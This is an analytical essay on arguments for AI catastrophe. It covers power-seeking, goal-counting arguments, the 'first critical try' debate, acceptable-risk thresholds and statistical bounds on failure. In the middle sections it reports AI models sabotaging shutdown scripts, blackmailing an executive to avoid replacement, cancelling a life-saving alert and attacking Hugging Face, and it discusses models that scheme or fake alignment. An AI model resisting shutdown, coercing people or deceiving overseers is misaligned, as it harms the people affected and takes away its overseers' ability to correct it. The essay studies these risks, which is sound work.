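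When different kinds of power favor different options, power may not predict which option an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. So which kind of power an agent picks depends on how many outcomes it likes.

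Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No rational agent of this kind would prefer anything else to it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will be more informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about systems in a world of many rivals, where such power is out of reach.

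But an agent also has to consider what it would give up. Suppose a successful bid for absolute power gives it the outcome it likes best, worth 1, and a failed bid leaves it with 0. If it expects u without making a bid, it should bid only when its chance of success is greater than u. An agent that expects 0.95 without a bid would need a chance above 95%, while one that expects 0.001 would take a 1% chance. The argument for catastrophe therefore works only if agents are hard to satisfy or very likely to succeed. A goal such as filling the universe with paperclips is dangerous partly because an agent could achieve so little of it while living alongside people.

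One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power does reduce another's, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to each other, which may well be true of people and a misaligned AI. Tarsney adds that he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

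### Counting goals

In 2020, Yampolskiy wrote that the first general AI would be "essentially randomly drawn" from the designs that are easiest to make. He argued that even if safe designs exist, they are a tiny minority of infinitely many possible designs, so the chance of getting one by luck is infinitely small. The general form of this counting argument is that far more possible goals are harmful than harmless, so an AI will probably have a harmful one.

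The counting argument's conclusion doesn't follow without a probability for each goal. Suppose a system could have any of 1,000 goals, and 999 of them are harmful. If all the goals are equally likely, the probability of a harmful one is 99.9%. If training makes the harmless goal 9,000 times as likely as each harmful one, that probability is about 10%. A large number of possible bad outcomes doesn't by itself make a bad outcome likely, so the counting argument has the same flaw as the inference from a missing proof to a likely disaster.

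Yampolskiy's version also conflates two sets of designs. He says that AI will be drawn from the designs that are easiest to make, but that safe designs are rare among all possible designs. Safe designs could be rare overall but common among the easy ones, or the reverse. Because there are infinitely many possible designs, the share that is safe also depends on how one counts them.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised a counting argument about scheming, where a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. They objected that the argument relies on an unjustified uniform distribution over goals, and that similar reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail on all new data. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then labels 1,000 new photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, all consistent with the photographs it trained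 on. Fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ of these gets at least 90% of the labels right, yet ordinary networks routinely do so.

Defenders can answer that this objection counts the wrong things. Training favours simple rules that fit the data, which is why networks can recognise cats they weren't trained on. But several goals may fit the same training data. "Do what people would want" and "do what people will rate highly" lead to the same behaviour as long as the raters notice everything, and the second may be simpler to learn. This is a good reply, but it replaces the count with a claim about which goals training favours, and we would need evidence from training to assess that claim.

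Another answer is that we don't need a high probability to be worried. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He is right, but that gives us no reason to believe in a 99% chance.

### How far wrong goals miss

There is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that had to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But this goal was close to the one its designers had in mind, whereas a goal drawn at random from all possible goals would probably have had nothing to do with keys or chests.

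A goal can be close to the intended one and still be disastrous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test treatments on them. But a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and Thorstad sees no reason to fear it. He argues that misalignment leads to catastrophe only if the system either cares far too little about whether it disempowers people or values something else so much that it outweighs any harm to them.

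Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme errors, because language models understand morality and instructions well. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model will do when it is working towards a goal on its own.

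### Tests of trained models

Experiments can test directly whether models resist shutdown and whether they will hurt people to reach a goal. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by changing the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down.

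The 79 runs fit instrumental convergence, since o3 couldn't finish its problems if the computer was off. But if o3 had valued staying on above everything else, one extra sentence would hardly have made such a difference. It may mostly have been unsure whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. The 7 runs are harder to explain away, because o3 disobeyed a plain instruction when nothing important was at stake.

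In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from the same year, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for an invented company and read messages showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him.

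These results are evidence against the hope that understanding morality will be enough to stop a model from hurting people. They don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals. Newer models may also behave differently.

Neither study measured how a model's willingness to cause harm changes with the amount of harm. Researchers could test this by keeping a scenario the same and increasing the harm from a lost file to one death to thousands. If willingness fell steeply, as in the fast decline in the table, catastrophic harm would be much rarer than the blackmail figures suggest. If it hardly fell at all, that would remove one of the main reasons to doubt the step from lost control to catastrophe.

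## Having only one chance, and who must prove what

People usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. This doesn't work for a failure that leaves nobody to fix it. Researchers could run the shutdown and blackmail experiments safely because the models couldn't do any real damage. For the same reason, the results don't settle how a model would behave if it could do such damage.

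Irreversible failure affects the argument for catastrophe in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can make disaster more likely, because people may first discover an error when it is already fatal. It also lowers the probability of disaster that people should accept, just as someone has good reason to refuse to bet their house on a coin toss even though the size of the bet doesn't change the odds.

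### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of the list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system runs with enough intelligence to kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

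Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour carries over as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it might not. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may appear only at the dangerous stage, and others may come back after an early fix. A system with the wrong goals might also pretend to be aligned. If we guess that such deception begins after about half of the problems have appeared, the other half will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their developers.

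None of this depends on Rice's theorem. Yudkowsky writes that he isn't asking for "provable" alignment and doesn't think the problem would be impossible even for ordinary human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries. He would count any outcome with survivors as a success. So rejecting everything Yampolskiy infers from the impossibility results doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe the problem as a gap between Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still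 beat him up, but they won't be able to once he commands the army.

Researchers could test an AI by trying to trick it into believing it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would work only on systems weak enough to be fooled. They compare AI research to physics before Einstein. Newtonian mechanics had passed a huge number of tests, but anyone who relied on it to send a probe at close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

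Newton's theory is a good example of how a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but we can't infer from it how often this happens. The same theory also worked in new conditions when engineers used it to send the first space probes to the Moon.

### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and he accepts that there will be a critical try. But he argues that people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it.

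Researchers can already study alignment failures in small models. Developers also keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent, so Christiano thinks alignment doesn't have to survive one drastic jump. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before any system can overpower humanity.

He answers the point about deception by arguing that people can study it in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die and the problems it would have hidden no longer matter, but if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. This argument holds only if a solution found in weaker systems still works in stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

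Christiano concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder for science.

In her review of the 2025 book, Clara Collier went further and argued that if AI progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that people might learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but wouldn't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

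The same disagreement appears in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. One participant argued that there will be many generations of Bob, each with a slightly more important real job than the last, and that if they are untrustworthy, people will see larger and larger failures. If it still ends in disaster, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all". Another replied that however many failures people fix along the way, the final test of their monitoring comes only when an AI can really take over, and they can't repeat it.

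Both are right, because there can be many chances to learn but only one chance to apply the lessons when it counts. The important question is how well the lessons carry over. As another comment put it, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions can differ in ways that don't affect the result.

Yudkowsky's best reason to expect an important difference between weak and strong systems is that a system with bad goals gains from rebelling only if it is strong. But a system with only a 10% chance of taking over might still try if it expected stronger rivals to replace it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also revealed a serious problem long before anyone thought they could take over the world. This supports the prediction of visible failures, but it doesn't show that repairs made afterwards will work on a much stronger system.

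We can put the dispute into a formula. Let q be the chance that the lessons carry over. Suppose the probability of catastrophe on the critical try is 2% if they do and 90% if they don't. The overall probability is then

q × 2% + (1 − q) × 90%

| Chance that the lessons carry over | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |

All three rows assume that there is only one chance, so we can't use that assumption alone to decide which row is right. Even if the lessons never carried over, the result would be 90%. Anyone who argues for 99% also has to explain why an attempt without useful lessons would almost never succeed.

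### How often first attempts fail

Rocket builders face a milder version of the problem. They can test engines and computers on the ground, but they can't test a whole rocket in flight without flying it. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists the early flights of new rockets since 2010:

| Flight | Failures | Flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 | 26 | 27% |
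| Third | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 | 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 | 12 | 0% |

Learning isn't the only reason the rate falls. Terran 1 and RS-1 each failed on their only flight, so they count only in the first row. The rockets that reached a fifth flight may have been better from the start.

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted failures in the first two flights of each new or substantially modified rocket since 1980, including only developers who already had at least five successful launches. They found 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 10%. For a hypothetical new rocket with an unusually large number of engines, they estimated a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight, falling to 1.3% after ten flights without a failure. They also found that standard risk calculations had been too optimistic about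 early flights, because those calculations describe a mature rocket whose worst design errors engineers have already found and fixed.

So there is good evidence that a first attempt can be much riskier than a later one, and that engineers who rely on calculations can underestimate the difference. But the rocket data also partly support Christiano. Experienced developers failed far less often than the mixed group in the table, which includes many newcomers. Part of that gap exists because Cross and Vesely included second flights and new versions of old rockets.

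The choice of cases makes a large difference to the result. An article in The Space Review counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each rocket family since Sputnik. Another article in the magazine objected that the earliest rockets are a poor guide to modern ones, because at first almost nobody knew how to build one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses this by requiring that failure probability estimates for rockets with fewer than two flights take account of earlier rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances.

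Superintelligence has no such earlier cases, so we can't simply borrow the 10% or the 45%. Rocket engineers understand the physics of flight far better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network. An AI might also behave well in tests in order to be deployed, which a rocket can't do. And when a rocket explodes, its builders and all their competitors can study the wreckage.

In some ways AI looks safer than rockets. A rocket misses orbit unless nearly everything works for several minutes. An AI system can have many errors without causing a catastrophe, because an error would have to lead to lost control, and lost control to disaster. The rockets are best seen as evidence that inexperience raises the chance of failure, but they don't show how high that chance is for AI.

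### Setting fire to the atmosphere

At least once, people have had to judge whether something would cause a catastrophe without being able to risk a trial. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to make the nitrogen nearby fuse too, and the reaction might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this wouldn't happen. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945.

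Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller analysis in 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so they assumed a very high rate. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest at a temperature roughly a thousand times higher than a fission bomb reaches, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. They expected another kind of energy loss to widen the margin.

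This case is a good counterexample to the idea that a risk must be high if nobody can test it. The physicists could not prove that the atmosphere was safe, and they still wanted more research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. But they had identified a specific mechanism and a condition it had to meet, and they had deliberately chosen assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

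Nobody has a similar calculation for superintelligence. We don't know which quantities to compare, so we can't say whether we have a safety factor of 1.6 or fall short of safety by a factor of 100. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this is a bad position from which to make a first attempt. But being unable to rule out a high probability of catastrophe doesn't show that the probability is high.

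Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

Toby Ord and two colleagues drew a general lesson about such mistakes in 2010. When someone claims that a risk is extremely small, the chance that their reasoning is wrong often matters more than the number they calculated. Suppose someone calculates that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original estimate.

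### How much risk is acceptable

The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In her account, that figure was the most risk he would accept, though people often repeat it as an estimate of the danger. Bethe disputed the story because he thought the calculations had shown the reaction to be impossible.

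The simplest rule for setting such a limit is not to build something if

p × L > B

where p is the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss if it happens and B is the benefit of building. The highest acceptable probability is therefore B/L. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, that limit is 0.01%. A 0.1% risk is already ten times too high, because the expected loss is ten times the benefit. (Strictly, the benefit should count only if no catastrophe happens, but this makes almost no difference when p is so small.)

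If we instead decide that the loss is a million times the benefit, the limit falls to one in a million. The AI system hasn't changed, so p is still 0.1%. People also disagree about L for moral reasons, such as whether to count future generations who would never be born.

Someone who believes that p is 0.1% and someone who believes that it is 99% can therefore both oppose building superintelligence. An argument can justify a ban without showing that doom is nearly certain. This distinction came up in a dispute between defenders of the 2025 book and the philosopher William MacAskill. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that nobody should be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he had criticised the book's stronger claim, that the chance is much higher than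 10%. He is right to distinguish these claims, even if a 10% chance would be more than enough reason to stop.

The rule also strongly supports waiting. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000.

But the simple rule assumes that holding back is safe. If other people will build the system anyway, a developer has to compare the risk of building with the risk of not building. Suppose a careless company will create a superintelligence with a 30% risk of catastrophe unless a careful company builds one first with a 20% risk. The careful company would reduce the danger by going ahead, but every company has a motive to believe that it is the careful one.

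Yudkowsky's own standard is surprisingly low for this reason. He expects that two years after the first group gains the ability to destroy the world with AI, five more groups will have it. He says he would therefore accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, if it could do something large enough to prevent the others from building a deadly one. Under the simple rule this would be an outrageous gamble, and it makes sense only if he is right that the alternative is almost certain death.

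### Who has to supply the evidence

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy complains that all research on AI control assumes the problem has a solution, although nobody has established this. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled* turns this into a rule that developers should not build AI without proof that people can control it.

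This is more reasonable as a condition for building superintelligence than for doing research. Often the only way to show that a problem has a solution is to find one, so if people had to show that control is possible before they studied it, they might never be able to start. Yampolskiy wants more money for safety research, so the sensible reading is that researchers may look for a method of control, but companies shouldn't build superintelligence until someone has found one.

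Making companies supply the evidence can be a good rule even if most of their products are safe. A company knows its design better than the public does, and it makes the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Drug companies have to test a new medicine before they sell it, but this requirement doesn't imply that every untested medicine is harmful.

A company that wants a US licence to launch a rocket has to supply numerical evidence about the risk, but it doesn't have to prove that nothing will go wrong. Under the FAA's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, an applicant has to account for the chance of failure in each phase of a flight. US rules generally allow a launch if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than one in 10,000. A company can therefore get a licence for a rocket that may well explode, as long as it is very unlikely to hurt anyone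 on the ground.

Regulators can also assume a high risk until they see better evidence. In 2000 the FAA proposed treating every rocket as having a 31% chance of failure on each of its first 15 flights, and 10% on each of the next 15. It later preferred a less rigid method. A fixed figure can be a prudent default, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding about a particular rocket.

Using Yampolskiy's demand to support a high probability of catastrophe makes the same mistake. Concluding that control must be impossible because nobody has shown it to be possible is an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence for a claim as proof that the claim is false. By the same reasoning, someone who found a gap in every proof that control is impossible could conclude that it must be possible.

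Failing to find a method of control, like failing to find a proof, is evidence that none exists only if people have searched well. But Yampolskiy himself describes the problem as poorly understood and poorly researched, which makes the failure to solve it much weaker evidence. Christiano similarly argues that MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction is only weak evidence that no such AI can exist, because society has put so little effort into the problem.

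If Yampolskiy demands a provable guarantee of safety, and he is right that nobody can ever have one, then no developer could meet his condition, and he would be asking for a permanent ban. That might be the right policy, but he would have to defend it by comparing the risks and benefits, since we can't infer the size of either from the lack of a guarantee.

The obvious objection is that demanding certainty would forbid nearly every technology. Nobody could have proved in advance that the first vaccines, aeroplanes or power stations would never cause a disaster. Refusing to build a technology can't be proved safe either, because people may die of diseases it would have cured. If every choice required certainty, we couldn't justify either option.

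Defenders of precaution can answer that they want a stricter standard only where the harm could be irreversible. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and engineers can change the design, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Waiting also does serious harm, including deaths that nobody can undo, but a society that waits can usually change its mind later. In a related approach, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This doesn't require anyone to prove that a technology is safe.

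I find no version of precaution that can do without probabilities altogether.

People can imagine a way for almost any invention to end the world, so a precautionary rule has to set a minimum level of plausibility. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, and the collider went ahead. Advanced AI has no such record. There is already evidence of AI systems sabotaging their own shutdown and breaking out of test environments, so a catastrophe is plausible enough to take seriously, even at a probability far below 99%.

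How early to act depends partly on the dispute about the first critical try. Transformer's *Book Review*, though critical of Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that shutting everything down now may be sensible if there might be no warning before superintelligence. Someone who expects a series of smaller disasters first has more reason to let development continue for now, if they also expect companies and governments to stop when those disasters come.

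## How statistical bounds on failure are made

Holding AI to a numerical standard like the one US rules set for rocket launches requires probabilistic assurance. This is evidence that supports an upper bound on the probability of failure, with a stated confidence. The simplest such evidence is a series of tests with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of the situations it meets in use, and a tester tries it in n of those situations, chosen at random. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a system that fails often is unlikely to pass them all. For example, a system that fails 5% of the time would pass 100 tests in a row only about once in 170 attempts.

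To find an upper bound, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the system fails at most about 3/n of the time. That bound is 1% after 300 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure among the n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

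"95% confident" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. It's easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. Suppose a company builds 1,000 systems that all fail slightly more than 1% of the time and gives each of them 300 tests. About 50 will pass every test, and the 1% bound will be wrong for all of them.

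The rule assumes that the tests follow the operating distribution, which is the mix of situations the system meets in use, with their frequencies. It also assumes that the results are independent, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the system doesn't change between testing and use. Finally, it assumes that the tester counts every attempt. If engineers repair a system each time it fails a series of tests and then start a new series, a lucky pass becomes more likely. If none of the repairs helps and the failure rate is exactly at the bound, the chance that at least one of ten series shows no failures is 40%.

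### Three billion hours

The same rule works for hours of operation instead of separate tests. A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone, with 95% confidence, takes about three billion hours without a failure. One unit would need about 340,000 years to run that long, and a thousand units running side by side would need 340 years. The extra units would add nothing unless they met different situations.

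Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if the target is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini considered it unreasonable that the official target exempted software faults.

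Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut in which testers fix each bug they find, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend had continued, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. They repeated the calculation for five other programs. Just finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

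Frequent bugs show up early and rare ones late. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can assume the new fault is small.

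Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, except for systems that receive few inputs and take little time to test. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for the same reliability target would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. Aircraft controls handle about ten inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. The exception might cover an AI system that makes only a few important decisions, if the tests were realistic and somebody could judge each decision that fast.

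Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion after considering other kinds of evidence. Combining test results with evidence about how engineers built the software justifies claiming higher reliability, but not high enough, and they saw no solution at the time for systems that rely on complex software. Ashmore (2014) is a little more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

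None of this implies that aircraft software is dangerous. A million hours without a failure can't support a bound below three failures per million hours, but the true rate may be a thousand times lower. If nobody can run enough tests to establish a bound, the lack of one is as weak a sign of danger as the lack of a proof.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results, such as how complicated it is, how carefully it was built and how similar systems have performed. They can combine this knowledge with the test results using Bayes' rule, but first they have to express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before any testing.

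A uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, adds very little to the test results. After n tests without a failure, it gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next use fails, or about one in 1,000 after 1,000 tests. A prior that favors low failure rates gives a lower figure, but that figure may depend on details the engineer has no basis for choosing, such as whether a rate of one in a million is more likely than one in a billion.

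Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to deal with this problem. The engineer states only one or two beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system has no faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it does have some. Before any tests, the worst possibility is that a faulty system always fails, so the chance of failure on the first use could be as high as 10%. One clean test rules that out. After n clean tests, the worst possibility is a faulty system with a failure rate of about 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause a failure on the next use.

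A system with a failure rate of 1/n has about a 37% chance of passing all n tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system that passed is faulty is then

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 3.9%

After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next use fails is at most 0.039/n. For 1,000 tests, that bound is about one in 25,000, compared with one in 1,000 under the uninformative prior. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the engineer would need about 39 million hours without a failure instead of a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying nine hours a day would collect 39 million hours in 12 years, but people would already be flying in them.

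The bound depends on whether the 90% is justified. If the engineer should have said 50%, the chance of failure on the next use could be seven times higher. Passing tests can't justify the 90% on its own, because a system with a sufficiently rare fault will pass as many tests as people have time to run. Under the pessimistic prior, the chance that the system will eventually fail therefore stays at 10%, however many tests it passes.

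### A component that may be perfect

A program with no faults never fails, so confidence that it has none holds however long it runs. If engineers are 90% sure that some flight software is free of faults, there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever cause a failure. A rate of one failure per billion hours allows about the same risk over a fleet's lifetime. Engineers can't test software for three billion hours, but they can analyse a simple program, or prove it correct, and reasonably become 90% sure that it has no faults.

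In this approach, a proof is strong evidence but not a guarantee. Researchers found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems whose proofs relied on false assumptions. An engineer who accounts for such cases might estimate a 99% chance that a newly verified program has no faults.

In 2012 Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby worked out how to use a number like this in a system with two channels. For example, a nuclear reactor might have two programs that can each shut it down in an emergency. Channel A is a complicated program, and channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail at the same time.

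Multiplying the two failure rates would be a mistake, because the emergencies that are hard for A may also be hard for B. Littlewood and Rushby multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

This works because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency comes up. If we already know how often A fails, learning that B has a fault doesn't make A more likely to fail in a given emergency. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

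Suppose A fails in at most one emergency in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean tests to support, and B has a 99% chance of having no fault. The chance that both fail is then at most one in 100,000 per emergency. Testing the whole system to that level would take about 300,000 clean tests. (Strictly, the bound on A has its own 5% doubt, which a full calculation would include.)

The weak point is a mistake that affects both channels, such as a wrong specification that both teams followed. If such a mistake has a one-in-10,000 chance of existing, and we assume it would always make both channels fail, the bound rises to about 11 in 100,000. Most of that bound comes from the shared mistake, so better testing of A would hardly lower it.

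Melo and colleagues proposed a filtered neural network with much the same structure, since harm requires both a bad output from the network and a fault in the filter.

### The chance of harm from one prompt

Many of the properties people want from AI, such as not giving harmful advice, have no known formula that a proof could use. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, lists this among the limits of formal verification, along with the difficulty of applying it to large systems. Statistical methods can work from examples of failure instead, provided that someone can recognise them.

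*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts with the smallest useful case, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one at random.

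Researchers can estimate an upper bound on a model's failure rate by generating many answers and counting the harmful ones. Nazeri and colleagues then use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard technique from 1934 that gives exact bounds for any number of failures. If none of n answers is harmful, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3.7/n. This is slightly higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the method divides the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower bound.

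Nazeri and colleagues contribute a way to find lower bounds. If a harmful answer begins with three tokens whose probabilities are 1%, 50% and 20%, the chance of that beginning is 0.1%. Finding it proves that the probability of harm is at least 0.1%, and finding other harmful answers raises this bound. They guide the search with a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless answers. If the pattern distinguishes them poorly, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the lower bound is still correct.

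The experiments covered two small models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, and four prompts about explosives, breaking into a Wi-Fi network and robbing a bank. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The new method gave lower bounds between zero and about 1.3 in a million, while the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds were between 3.8% and 28%. The upper bounds were so high because 1,000 tokens made up only about 11 to 95 answers.

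At one setting for the bank robbery prompt, the true probability of a harmful answer could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 in a million to 10%. A lower bound can show that a model sometimes gives harmful answers, but not that it is safe enough. Only the upper bounds could justify Nazeri and colleagues' description of their work as safety certification, and those come from the old method. Establishing an upper bound of one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless answers to the same prompt.

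The assumption that the samples are independent is unusually secure here, because the software generates each answer separately. The other assumptions need more care. Both bounds apply only to one prompt, one setting for the randomness of the answers and one maximum length, which was 128 tokens in most of the experiments. Both also assume that the judge correctly identifies harmful answers. In three experiments the judge was a short list of words, so an answer could count as harmful just for naming a common chemical, and a dangerous answer that used none of the listed words could count as harmless. The lower bound also requires access to the model's probabilities and assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues.

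### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Users send a model many different queries, and most of the danger may come from a few unusual ones. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 typical queries, gets one answer to each and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per query, which would allow about 300 failures in 100,000 queries from users.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same 1,000 queries by measuring how likely each one is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. One query may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and another of one in a billion, but a single answer to either would almost certainly look fine.

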